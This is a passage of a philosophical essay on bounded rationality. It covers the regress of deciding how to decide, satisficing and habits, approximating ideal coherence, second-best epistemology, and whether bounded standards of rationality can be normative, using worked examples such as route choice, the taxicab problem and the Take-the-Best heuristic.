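The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 against the view that acting intelligently requires intelligent planning beforehand, because that planning would itself require earlier planning, without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that some endless series are harmless. Game theorists, for example, often assume that the players all know the rules, all know that they all know them, and so on forever, yet this condition can be defined without mentioning infinity. Mongin counts a series of decisions about how to decide as harmless if, from some level on, adding another level no longer changes the recommendation.

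He tests optimization with a simplified version of a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. In the model, a firm's best output depends on the wage it pays. The firm pays the same wage to the programmers it employs to work out a production rule. Suppose the best output is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high.

If we ignore the programmers' pay, the best rule is "produce 100 if the wage is low and 60 if it is high". Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement the more different decisions it includes. When the wage is low, the simpler rule "produce 100" gives the same output for less money, and when the wage is high, so does "produce 60". The best second-level plan is therefore to choose the rule "produce 100" when the wage is low and the rule "produce 60" when it is high. But this plan also has two cases, so a simpler plan will replace it once a third calculation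 includes its cost. Each calculation includes the cost of the one below it but not its own.

Mongin proves that, under his assumption about costs, the series never settles unless the original rule recommends the same output at every wage. Thorstad points out that this exception is little help, because a procedure that gives the same answer in all circumstances is usually a bad one.

The proof depends on the assumption that the wage affects costs at every level, and Mongin says the regress would be quite different without it. The proof also concerns rules more than output. If all the simple rules cost the same, the recommended output when the wage is low is 100 units at every level of the series, so the firm's best output is definite and only the best way of deciding on it keeps changing.

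Mongin concludes that optimizing is sometimes irrational. He thinks a good principle of choice should be "reflectively coherent", meaning that it gives the same recommendation when we also apply it to the agent's use of it. One objection is that no principle could pass this test. He answers that a firm could optimize up to some level and then stick with the result, so that the series settles, though possibly on a very inefficient method. He says this argument works if the burden of proof is on the defenders of optimization, but that it falls short of an impossibility theorem.

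### A complete list of options

The economist Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reached a more hopeful result. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Like Hacking, Lipman lets an agent treat something as possible until they have ruled it out, so the prize is uncertain for this person even though arithmetic determines its value.

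The person now has more options than taking the $100 or the prize, such as testing the number on a computer. But they may not know how long the test would take. They could buy a book of algorithms to reduce that uncertainty, but may not know how useful the book would be. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which creates further options for reducing it.

Lipman asks whether this process can ever produce a complete list. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of options the agent has once we include every way of reducing that uncertainty. The list is complete when

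O = D(U(O))

so that repeating the step adds nothing new. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

Repeating the step once for every whole number does not generally produce a complete list. Someone could plan to do a computation about the prize, then one about the available tests, then one about ways of choosing a test, and so on with no highest level. This plan does not appear at any finite stage, because each stage includes only procedures that draw on lower stages. Lipman therefore collects everything from the finite stages and continues from there, using transfinite numbers, which extend counting past infinity. He proves that the process reaches a complete list if continued long enough.

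The proof needs only weak assumptions. Adding new options must not change how the agent sees the old ones, and there must be some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without such a limit, the agent could ask, for any set of possibilities, whether the truth lies in that set. A set always has more subsets than members, so there would always be more questions than the possibilities could describe.

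Lipman's theorem is compatible with Mongin's because they address different questions. Mongin asks whether the best method stays the same as we count more of the costs, while Lipman asks whether we can list all the options an agent could consider. Lipman assumes that, once the list is complete, the agent chooses whichever option it thinks is best, however mistaken it may be. He thinks we could not make sense of someone who thought one option was best but chose another.

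This answers the charge that economists contradict themselves when they model limited agents as choosing the optimal method, but it does not provide a standard for evaluating those agents. Agents must be able to violate a normative standard, and nobody in the model can choose badly. Someone who takes the $100 because they wrongly believe that testing a 500-digit number takes a year has still chosen "optimally" in Lipman's sense.

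An agent also could not use the theorem to find a good method, because it shows that a complete list of procedures exists without showing how to construct it. Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, works through the infinite series. He also notes that no procedure on the list can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

### Stopping at a habit

According to the economist Leif Johansen, whom Conlisk quotes, "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." The philosopher Jon Elster similarly held that the way out of the regress is to stop deliberating at some level and act, and that a person can do this rationally by satisficing.

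A traveller who always looks for the route with fewer train changes gets an average of 9.1 and never compares methods, so the regress never starts. Another traveller may also avoid the regress by guessing out of habit, but get 8. Thorstad's objection to Elster is that acting without further thought does not guarantee a satisfactory result. He adds that satisficing raises more questions to deliberate about, such as what level to aim for and when to adjust it.

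Experience may have improved people's habits. Conlisk considers whether people could gradually learn how much to think, and finds that this requires rather special conditions. They must face a long series of problems that remain hard enough for thinking to take effort, the best amount of thinking must be the same for each problem, and their adjustments must lead them to that amount. Someone who makes the same kind of trip every week may meet these conditions, but someone buying a first house does not. The people in the spider game, who had practice and immediate feedback, also met them.

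An agent can stop the regress by relying on a habit, which it doesn't need to justify before each use. We still need a standard to tell good habits from bad ones.

### Judging from outside

Bounded optimality provides such a standard by evaluating the whole program an agent runs, including any part that chooses among methods. A program that spends three minutes comparing methods is worth 7.6, and one that starts with the heuristic is worth 9.1. A program's value already reflects all the time it uses, so there is no remaining time to account for at a higher level. The standard does not require the best program to prove that it is the best.

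This avoids the regress, but the traveller cannot use the standard without spending effort on the comparison. It is a standard for an observer, such as a designer, a psychologist or the author of a guidebook. Observers also spend effort on their comparisons, but they can share the results. Suppose a thousand people would otherwise have guessed which route to take. If a guidebook tells them to take the one with fewer changes, each of them gains 1.1 from a comparison that its author made once.

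Critics often complain that agents cannot use the ideal standard to decide what to do. Agents cannot use bounded optimality this way either, so its defenders cannot rely on that complaint alone. They can still argue that agents are able to meet the bounded standard but not the ideal one. A traveller can meet the bounded standard on every trip by following a good habit, without knowing why it is good. The ideal standard requires reliably picking the better route without taking any time to choose, and no habit available to the traveller will do that.

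### Good methods and bad choices

The other paradox would remain even if agents could find the best method without effort. In an example from Thorstad, someone books a hotel for a conference by satisficing. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles of the venue, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one for nearly $150.

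Her method treats a price of $149 the same as $1 and ignores anything missing from her list of requirements, and under it a hotel's strengths can't make up for a weakness. It is still a reasonable way to book a room, because comparing every hotel on every feature would take far too long. But if someone pointed out what she had passed up, she would probably change her booking.

The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, writing in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort. Most people would prefer a theory that avoids this conclusion.

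How serious the paradox is depends on which credences we use to evaluate the choice. After using the heuristic, the traveller may reasonably have a credence of 0.9 that it has picked the better route. Taking that route then has an expected utility of 9.6, compared with 6.4 for the other. A standard like Hacking's requires only coherence with what the agent has worked out, so the choice was rational by that standard even on the trip where it turned out badly. The choice looks irrational only if we require the traveller's credences to reflect everything that follows from the map and timetable.

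The hotel booking is harder to defend in this way. The guest could see the details of the better room, and she would have realized she preferred it if she had thought for a moment. Her choice would be a mistake even under a standard that excuses people for not doing long calculations.

The mismatch can also go the other way. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Thorstad describes a head of security with seventeen hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen before drawing a conclusion. Her belief fits the evidence very well, but she wasted two working days reaching it.

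### Denying one side of the conflict

One way to remove the paradox is to deny that the choice was irrational. Simon's definition of procedural rationality suggests that a choice is as rational as the method that produced it. On this view, the traveller and the hotel guest both chose rationally. An agent who knows a good method can use this standard by following the method and accepting the result.

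Thorstad objects to it with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people quickly answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

People cannot check every quick answer that occurs to them, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. There is some evidence that people have such a policy. They take longer over the bat-and-ball puzzle, and feel less sure of their answers, than with versions that contain no trap. Their policy for checking may therefore be rational even though their reasoning about the puzzle is bad. If rationality passes down from the policy to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, then "10 cents" is a rational answer and so is a bet on it, which is hard to believe.

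A defender of Simon's view could reply that whether a choice is rational depends only on the reasoning that directly produced it, and that this reasoning was bad. But this reply requires us to evaluate the reasoning apart from the policy that allowed it. We then need an explanation of why we can't also evaluate choices apart from the reasoning that led to them.

Another way to defend the choice is to lower the standard it must meet. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act can be right if it is good enough, even if a better one was available. He imagined someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it difficult to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity. He adds that people who learn of their mistakes in psychology experiments often withdraw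 their answers rather than insist that the answers were good enough.

We could instead deny that the method was rational, on the grounds that a rational method never leads to a wrong choice. The traveller would then have to do the full calculation, which is worth 8.5 instead of 9.1. The contestant with ten seconds to factor 82,717 would have no rational method. Thorstad notes that rejecting standards for methods in this way means giving up much of the theory of bounded rationality.

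### Evaluating each level separately

Thorstad defends level separation, a view on which both verdicts are correct. He holds that we should evaluate acts, methods and ways of choosing methods directly, each by whether it is the best of its kind. The time and effort spent thinking count against a method but not against a route or a hotel room, so the best method can lead to a choice that is not the best. The hotel guest was rational in how she decided to look for a room but irrational in which room she booked, and there is no paradox because these are different decisions.

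The view resembles Bales's distinction between a standard of rightness and a decision procedure, but it adds that the procedure can itself be rational or irrational. Thorstad thinks theorists should generally give methods at least as much attention as choices. He describes a mother who is so busy working out how to pay for food, schooling and electricity that she takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. He thinks the loan was irrational but the way she divided her attention was rational. If we looked only at the loan, we might conclude that the eviction was her own fault.

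His argument that the loan was irrational is weaker. He says her family can blame her for it, which they could not do if it were rational. But the family might reasonably regret the loan without blaming her, especially if she could have seen the danger only by neglecting something more urgent.

Level separation also changes the regress from one problem that includes every level into several separate problems, each of which can have an answer regardless of the others. For very high levels, the answer may be not to deliberate at all. Thorstad suggests that people face only the first few levels, because they cannot respond to reasons at the higher ones. At the level of choosing methods, they may need only a feeling that an answer came too easily.

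This is a good reply to the worry that there might be no rational answer until we finish an infinite series, but it doesn't explain how the traveller is to find the answers. The heuristic is the best method, and it is best not to compare methods, so the traveller has to arrive at the heuristic by habit, advice or luck. Level separation gives an observer a clear set of evaluations, but it guides the agent only where the agent already has some idea of which method is good.

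It also means that "What should the traveller do?" can have more than one correct answer. On the trip where the heuristic fails, the traveller should take the route worth 10, should use a method that recommends the other route, and should not spend time looking for a better method. The traveller can do all three only by applying the heuristic and then ignoring its advice for no reason. Anyone who claims that a limited agent has a single correct solution therefore has to say whether it solves the problem of what to choose, how to choose, or how much to think about how to choose.

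Even among methods alone, the best one depends on where the agent starts. The heuristic is best for a traveller who already has it in mind, but guessing is better, by 8 to 7.6, for a traveller who would need three minutes to think of the heuristic. Bounded optimality can give a definite answer because it fixes the machine, the set of environments and when the program starts to run. Several programs may still tie for best, so only the highest value the agent can achieve is unique.

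## Whether coming closer to the ideal is better

Bounded optimality compares a program only with others that the same machine could run, so it does not use an agent without limits as a standard. Many philosophers think such an agent is still an ideal to approximate. Coherence comes in degrees, and on this view people should be as coherent as they can, even though nobody can be fully coherent.

Advice to come closer to an ideal makes sense only if doing so brings some of the benefits of reaching it. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel contrasts being the second choice for a dream job, which brings none of the benefits of getting it, with half learning a language, which is enough for a simple conversation. She argues that coherence is like the second case, in that becoming more coherent brings some of the benefits of full coherence.

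### Degrees of incoherence

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 to collect £1, a sure loss of 20p. If they lowered both credences to 0.55, they would spend £1.10, and the sure loss would halve to 10p.

To say how incoherent someone is, Staffel measures the distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones. According to Liz Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, she discusses four ways to do this. Absolute distance adds up the changes needed, Euclidean distance is distance in a straight line, and Chebyshev distance is the largest single change. The fourth, Kullback-Leibler divergence, comes from information theory. The first three give these results:

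| | Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 | Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss when each ticket pays £1 | 20p | 10p |
| Inaccuracy (sum of squared errors), rain or no rain | 0.52 | 0.505 |
| Absolute distance to coherence | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean distance to coherence | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Chebyshev distance to coherence | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A bookmaker can make any sure loss bigger by raising the stakes, so a measure based on losses has to divide by the stakes. Dividing by the largest single stake gives 0.2 for the first person, and dividing by the total staked gives 0.1. If the same person also has a credence of 0.6 that a team will win and 0.6 that it won't, the first figure rises to 0.4 while the second stays at 0.1. Dividing by the largest stake therefore fits better with the idea that two faults are worse than one.

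Staffel and the computer scientist Glauber De Bona proved in 2017 that if a person's credences move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, every step makes them more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. The theorem covers a large class of inaccuracy measures. Each adds up the inaccuracy of the separate credences, changes smoothly, and leads any coherent agent to expect its own credences to be more accurate than any others. Each is also convex, which roughly means that the same extra error adds more inaccuracy the further a credence already is from the truth. The nearest coherent credences must be found using the distance that matches the measure, which for squared errors is Euclidean distance. A year later they showed that some ways of approaching coherence reduce sure losses and improve accuracy at the same time.

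These guarantees cover only certain ways of becoming more coherent. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 lowers only the credence in rain, to 0.4. Their credences are now coherent, but if it rains, their inaccuracy is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which is worse than before. The theorem also doesn't show that the less incoherent of two people is more accurate. Someone with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain is more incoherent than someone with 0.55 in each, but if it rains, they are much more accurate, with an inaccuracy of 0.10 compared with 0.505.

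Molinari clarifies the comparison between people by showing that a person's degree of incoherence equals the guaranteed accuracy they miss. In the example, lowering each credence from 0.6 to 0.5 is sure to reduce inaccuracy by 0.02, which is also the squared Euclidean distance between the two pairs of credences. So the less incoherent person is always better in some respect only if it is always better to miss less guaranteed accuracy. Molinari finds this plausible but has no conclusive argument for it.

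A person's degree of incoherence can also depend on luck, as Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.1 in a cloudy dawn, 0.06 in a cloudy dawn followed by rain, and 0.06 in a cloudy dawn followed by a dry day. The last two should add up to 0.1 but add up to 0.12, an error of 0.02. If the dawn is cloudy and the farmer updates in the usual way, by dividing by 0.1, the credences in rain and in a dry day both become 0.6. They now add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the error is ten times as large. If the dawn is clear, and the farmer's credences about a clear dawn were coherent, the same procedure leaves the farmer coherent about rain.

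### The nearest coherent credences

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a bent coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has a credence of 0.2 in heads, but also a credence of 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them is sure to reduce his inaccuracy from 0.68 to 0.50, and he is no longer open to a sure loss of 60p. But the known chances support credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, which have an expected inaccuracy of only 0.32.

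The nearest coherent credences can also lead to worse choices. Suppose that Joshua has to choose between F, which is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and G, which is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the known chances, F has an expected value of 3.8 and G has an expected value of 4.6. If Joshua chooses by his credence in heads, he takes G now but will switch to F once that credence rises above one third. If he chooses by his credence in tails, he takes F now and will still take it when that credence rises to 0.5. Moving to the nearest coherent credences can therefore make this choice worse but cannot improve it.

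The philosopher James Joyce, whom Konek quotes, illustrates the point with the weather. Churchill in northern Manitoba has better weather than Vostok in Antarctica in every season, but someone who says so isn't recommending Churchill. Konek concludes that a sure loss is a sign of a defect but a poor measure of how well someone's credences guide action, since even conspiracy theorists can be perfectly coherent. He instead measures the value of the choices that credences lead to, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path to coherence improves both.

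Staffel has a reply to Joshua's case as well. Jackson reports that she favours taking all the requirements on credences together and measuring distance from the nearest credences that meet every one. For Joshua, these are 0.2 and 0.8. If x is a credence and p is the known chance, the expected squared error is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p)

and only the first term depends on the credence. Moving closer to the chances therefore always improves expected accuracy. This is a good result for those who think that people should approximate the ideal, but it helps only those who know which way to move. The contestant with ten seconds to factor 82,717 would be closer to the ideal with a higher credence in "181 and 457", but has no way to tell that these are the numbers to favour.

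Staffel accepts that her theory can be used to evaluate people's credences but not to tell a particular person how to change them. She thinks how to improve people's reasoning is a largely empirical question. This disappoints Jackson, who thinks philosophers could study norms that guide belief without turning to psychology or teaching methods, as they do in ethics.

Even as a standard of evaluation, closeness to the ideal has an odd result. Suppose two logic students meet an unfamiliar formula that is a logical truth. One has a credence of 0.5 in it, and the other is certain of it for no reason. The second student is closer to the ideal, but most people would call the first more rational. Staffel answers that certainty is the rational credence to have, but that the second student does not hold it rationally. Jackson objects that this answer requires everyone's evidence to fully support every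 logical truth, including truths they could never work out.

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* gives a similar case, in which someone infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, but by ordinary standards it is a lucky guess. Carr concludes that the second-best state need not be the one closest to the best.

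### The theory of the second best

In standard economic theory, an economy is efficient only if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents an economy from meeting one condition, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. For example, suppose a city cannot charge drivers for the congestion they cause. If it charges train passengers the full cost of their journeys, as the ideal requires, more people will drive, so a subsidized fare may be better.

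Partial compliance can still be good under the theorem. If the benefit of meeting each condition doesn't depend on whether the others are met, it is best to meet as many as possible. Meeting more conditions can make things worse when the benefit of one depends on another.

Daoust (2024) argues in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* that the same model applies to some problems about belief. In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (2024), he adds that incoherence can be the best option an imperfect agent has. Suppose a reliable forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, but an optimistic farmer cannot lower his credence of 0.6 in a dry day. To be coherent, he must have a credence of 0.4 in rain, which has an expected squared error of 0.32. A credence of 0.8 in rain is incoherent with his credence in a dry day, but its expected squared error is only 0.16.

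This counts against trying to satisfy as many requirements as possible, but not against Staffel's preferred measure. The ideal credences are 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in a dry day. The farmer with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 is closer to them, and more accurate, than the farmer with 0.4 and 0.6. When the aim is accuracy and the measure of distance matches the measure of accuracy, closeness to the credences that the evidence supports is a good guide to which state is better.

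With actions, coming closer to the ideal does not guarantee a better result. For example, two rowers sit on opposite sides of a boat, and one has hurt an arm and can pull at only half strength. If the other pulls at full strength, their combined effort is as close as possible to that of two healthy rowers, but the boat goes in a circle. They would do better if both pulled at half strength.

DiPaolo's *Second best epistemology* (2019) separates norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect agent would behave, from norms of compensation, which help imperfect agents allow for their faults. A doctor who never made mistakes would not need a colleague to check a dose. A real doctor who stopped asking for checks would behave more like the perfect one but would harm more patients.

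### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a well-known case of this kind in 1986. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best course is to accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the book would never be reviewed. If he declined, someone else would write a reasonably good review. Accepting is therefore part of the best course, but it would lead to the worst of the three outcomes.

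Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the review, although he also ought to accept and write it. Their opponents reply that he ought to accept because he is able to both accept and write the review, and that laziness should not release him from an obligation. The two sides disagree about whether to treat his future failure to write it as fixed.

This dispute disappears when the agent really cannot finish. Suppose the traveller choosing between two routes has only two minutes and starts the full calculation, which takes three. The calculation is the best method for someone with enough time, but here two minutes of it lower the payoff by 1 and the traveller still has to guess, so the average payoff is 7. Completing two thirds of the best method is therefore worse than guessing at once, which would have averaged 8, or using the heuristic, which would have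 averaged 9.1.

### Better methods that are less coherent

Limited agents may even have to give up coherence to choose better. In an example from Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, someone shopping for a car could always take the cheapest. This method is transitive, but the shopper would pass over a much safer car to save a few dollars. A sensible improvement is to ignore price differences of less than $1,000 and then choose the safer car if the safety ratings differ by more than one star. This rule can produce intransitive choices.

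| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The shopper now prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the shopper prefers C to A. The improved method usually picks better cars, but it can produce cycles like this one.

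Thorstad also argues that using a variety of methods increases the risk of incoherence. No simple method works well everywhere, so people do better with several. The more methods they use, the more likely they are to answer similar questions in conflicting ways.

These examples don't show that good choices require incoherence. The shopper could count each star as worth $1,000 and add up the totals, which would make A the best car and rule out cycles. But that takes more work, especially with ten features instead of two. Among methods that take little effort, a more coherent one may lead to worse choices, so a person with little time may reasonably accept some incoherence.

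### Simple rules against multiple regression

Simple rules save effort, and in some contests they have also been more accurate. Take-the-Best is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some scale, such as which of two cities is larger. It uses cues, such as whether a city has an airport, and ranks them by how often each points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the two. The person checks the best cue first, goes on to the next if the cities are tied, and stops at the first cue that favours one of them, ignoring the rest.

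In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 data sets, covering questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which weights the cues to fit the known cases as closely as possible, and with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a data set and then used it to predict the other half.

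| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. The usual explanation is overfitting. Any sample contains chance patterns as well as real ones, and a flexible method adjusts its weights to both. The chance patterns do not recur in new cases, so adjusting to them leads to errors.

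A smaller example shows how ignoring information can help. A farmer buys a field and wants to know its yield in a typical year. Fields in the district have typical yields that average 50 sacks an acre, with a variance (the average squared difference from the mean) of 25. The weather makes each harvest differ from the field's typical yield, with a variance of 100. The farmer can use the district average, the average of the field's own past harvests, or a weighted mixture of the two:

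| Basis for the estimate | Average squared error with 2 past harvests | Average squared error with 20 past harvests |
|---|---|---|
| District average only | 25 | 25 |
| Field's own harvests only | 50 | 5 |
| Best mixture | 16.7 | 4.2 |

With only two harvests, a farmer who ignores them does better than one who relies on them alone. But the best estimate combines the harvests with information about the district, and gives the harvests a weight of one third. An ideal agent whose initial credences matched the district would choose that weighting. It would never do better by ignoring free information, since it could give unreliable information little weight.

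The contests are therefore evidence against using multiple regression on small samples, but not against the ideal. Later comparisons support this reading. Nick Chater and colleagues reported in 2003 that several standard machine-learning methods, including a neural network and a decision tree, did about as well as Take-the-Best at comparing the sizes of German cities. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that Take-the-Best and tallying are extreme cases of a Bayesian method, and that less extreme versions, which give some information less weight without discarding it, predicted best.

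The results still raise a problem for the advice to approximate the ideal. An ideal agent uses all its evidence and starts from reasonable credences. Regression uses all the evidence but doesn't start from reasonable credences, and with little data it can do worse than a rule that does neither. Thorstad points out that in such cases a heuristic can be the rational choice even for someone who could easily use the more complex method.

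### Two kinds of ideal

Thorstad distinguishes two things a philosopher might mean by an ideal. The first, from Pasnau's *Epistemology Idealized*, is the most perfect state that beings like us could reach. Unlike Carr's ideal, it takes human limits into account. Pasnau's example is Descartes's notion of *scientia*, a body of knowledge in which everything is certain and evident, rests on equally certain foundations, and is within the knower's grasp. After describing such a state, a philosopher asks how much of it we can reasonably expect of ordinary people.

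The second kind of ideal is a standard that directly determines whether a belief or method is rational, such as "use the most reliable method available to you". To apply it, a philosopher describes the agent's environment and the fixed features of its mind, then works out what the standard permits. Thorstad thinks theories of bounded rationality should use such standards. He argues that they also suit philosophers who believe Bayesian norms apply to real people, since Pasnau treats Bayesian theory as describing a perfect state whose methods ordinary people could not follow.

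Second-best problems affect an ideal most when it is a perfect state, because only a perfect state is something to approach step by step. Someone who took a first step towards *scientia* by giving up every uncertain belief would have very few beliefs left. By contrast, a traveller who uses the best available method has fully met the standard of doing so, and has no further goal to approach.

Carr considers an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the world's tallest. Carr replies that only the top of the scale is free of convention. Even if that is true, knowing the top of the scale doesn't help the hiker compare the two mountains, because the hiker needs a way to measure their heights.

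An ideal can still be used to judge methods. The scores of the traveller's three methods, for example, depend partly on how often each method finds the route that an agent without limits would take. Incoherence can also reveal a mistake. If a person has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, at least one of them is too high. Which one to lower, and whether it is worth the time to find out, depends on the evidence and on what else the person has to do.

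## Whether a bounded standard can be normative

Coming closer to the ideal can make a limited agent's choices worse, so a bounded standard has to be a standard in its own right, rather than the ideal with an allowance for effort. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard can be normative in the way the ideal is.

A puzzle from Kahneman and Tversky helps to show what the disagreement is about. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a cab hits someone at night and drives away. The city has two cab companies, Green with 85 per cent of the cabs and Blue with 15 per cent. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a test shows that this witness identifies a cab's colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

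Several hundred people tried versions of the problem, and their most common answer was 0.8. But imagine 100 cabs, 15 of them Blue and 85 Green. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Blue cabs Blue, and would mistakenly call 17 of the Green cabs Blue as well. Only 12 of these 29 cabs really are Blue, so the probability is 12/29, or about 0.41. (Some critics say that the answer also depends on facts about witnesses that the puzzle leaves out, but suppose that these figures are all there is to go on.)

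Now suppose a tired juror has to answer this question. She has never studied probability and has no calculator. She answers 0.8. Has she violated a norm, or only failed to meet a standard that suits some other kind of agent?

### The main positions

In Jonathan Baron's usage, the norm is the calculation that gives 12/29. Whatever helps the juror reach that answer, such as telling her to imagine 100 cabs, is prescriptive. The norm doesn't change with the juror's limitations, so 0.8 is wrong even if she was tired. But Baron also uses the term "ultimate standards" for the best rules that people can follow, so even he treats them as more than advice.

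Thorstad distinguishes a weak and a strong way of giving bounded standards a higher status. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of evaluation, and a full account of human rationality must include both. The juror falls short of the ideal but may still be boundedly rational. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality and it depends on the agent's limits, so a theory that ignores those limits is a false theory of rationality rather than a true theory of a purer kind. Thorstad leans towards the strong reading but leaves the weak one open.

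In a blog post, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, Thorstad says that when people violate the rules of logic or probability, we can blame the agent or blame the theory. The same rules apply to "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", whose minds are very different. He finds this surprising, because everyone accepts that differences between bodies affect which physical actions are rational. He concludes that we should sometimes blame the theory. The juror may be at fault even on the strong reading, though, since she could probably imagine 100 cabs.

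Carr's position in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* lies between Baron's usage and the weak reading. Carr thinks ideal and bounded evaluations are both genuine, and both can be true of the juror because they hold different circumstances fixed. But Carr thinks we learn about the fundamental nature of rationality only from the ideal ones.

Gregory Wheeler, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, suggests that it may be time to stop talking about rationality altogether. Failing that, he says, anyone who uses the word should specify what they are evaluating, by which standard, and what follows from the evaluation.

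| | The ideal standard | A bounded standard |
|---|---|---|
| Baron's usage | Normative | Prescriptive |
| Carr | Normative and fundamental | Normative, but partly a product of convention and context |
| Thorstad's weak reading | One kind of rationality | Another kind, also needed for a full picture |
| Thorstad's strong reading | A mistaken account of rationality | The only kind of rationality |
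| Wheeler | Specify the standard and what it evaluates | The same |

### Carr's argument from robustness

Carr calls an evaluation robust if it is neither conventional nor seriously context-sensitive. A convention, in this sense, is a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the left, that helps people coordinate, though another would have worked equally well. An evaluation is seriously context-sensitive if it depends on a setting that varies with the context, and no setting is privileged. "Tall" is seriously context-sensitive, since we can compare a child with other children or with adults. The moral "ought" may not be, because if there is one true moral theory, it supplies a privileged setting, even for people who do not know what the theory is.

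The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only robust evaluations can describe what is fundamental about rationality.
2. To evaluate people by a bounded standard, we have to choose which of their limits to hold fixed.
3. No choice is privileged.
4. Convention also shapes how bounded evaluations rank everything that falls short of the ideal.
5. So bounded evaluations are not robust.
6. Ideal evaluations hold no cognitive limits fixed and concern only the top of the ranking, so they avoid both problems.
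7. So if any evaluations of rationality are robust, they are the ideal ones.

Carr supports the first premise by arguing that conventions depend on accidents of history. If there are fundamental truths about rationality, we should also be able to state them in language whose meaning does not shift with context. Premises 3 and 4 are independent, and Carr needs only one of them.

The case for premise 4 draws on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci's theory that we call each other rational or irrational to spread reliable ways of forming beliefs, so that we can trust what other people tell us. Trust works best when people share the same rules, but several sets of rules may be equally good. Suppose one person becomes 80 per cent confident that all quokkas (small Australian marsupials) have black noses after seeing 19, all with black noses, while another needs to see 23. Neither rule need be better,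 but the two people have a reason to settle on one.

Limited minds need further conventions. A student who immediately accepts "if p and q, then p" seems rational, but one who just as quickly accepts Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, seems to be guessing, although both are logical truths. People can learn only a few rules of inference, and many different short lists would serve them equally well, so our choice of which valid inferences to count as rational is partly arbitrary. A whole community needs an even simpler list. Carr compares this with Pig Latin being more popular than codes that replace every letter.

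### Which limits count

Premise 3 is easiest to test on the tired juror. The standard becomes less demanding as we hold more of her limits fixed:

| What we hold fixed | The best she can do |
|---|---|
| No cognitive limits | Be certain at once that the probability is 12/29 |
| Human memory and speed | Take a minute to imagine 100 cabs, then divide 12 by 29 on a calculator |
| Also the lack of a calculator | See that 12 is a little under half of 29, and answer "about 0.4" |
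| Also her lack of training | Notice that most cabs are Green, and answer something below 0.8 |
| Also her tiredness | Answer 0.8 |

If we hold fixed everything about an agent and her situation, then whatever she did was the best she could do, and she cannot violate the standard. We therefore need a reason to hold only some of these facts fixed.

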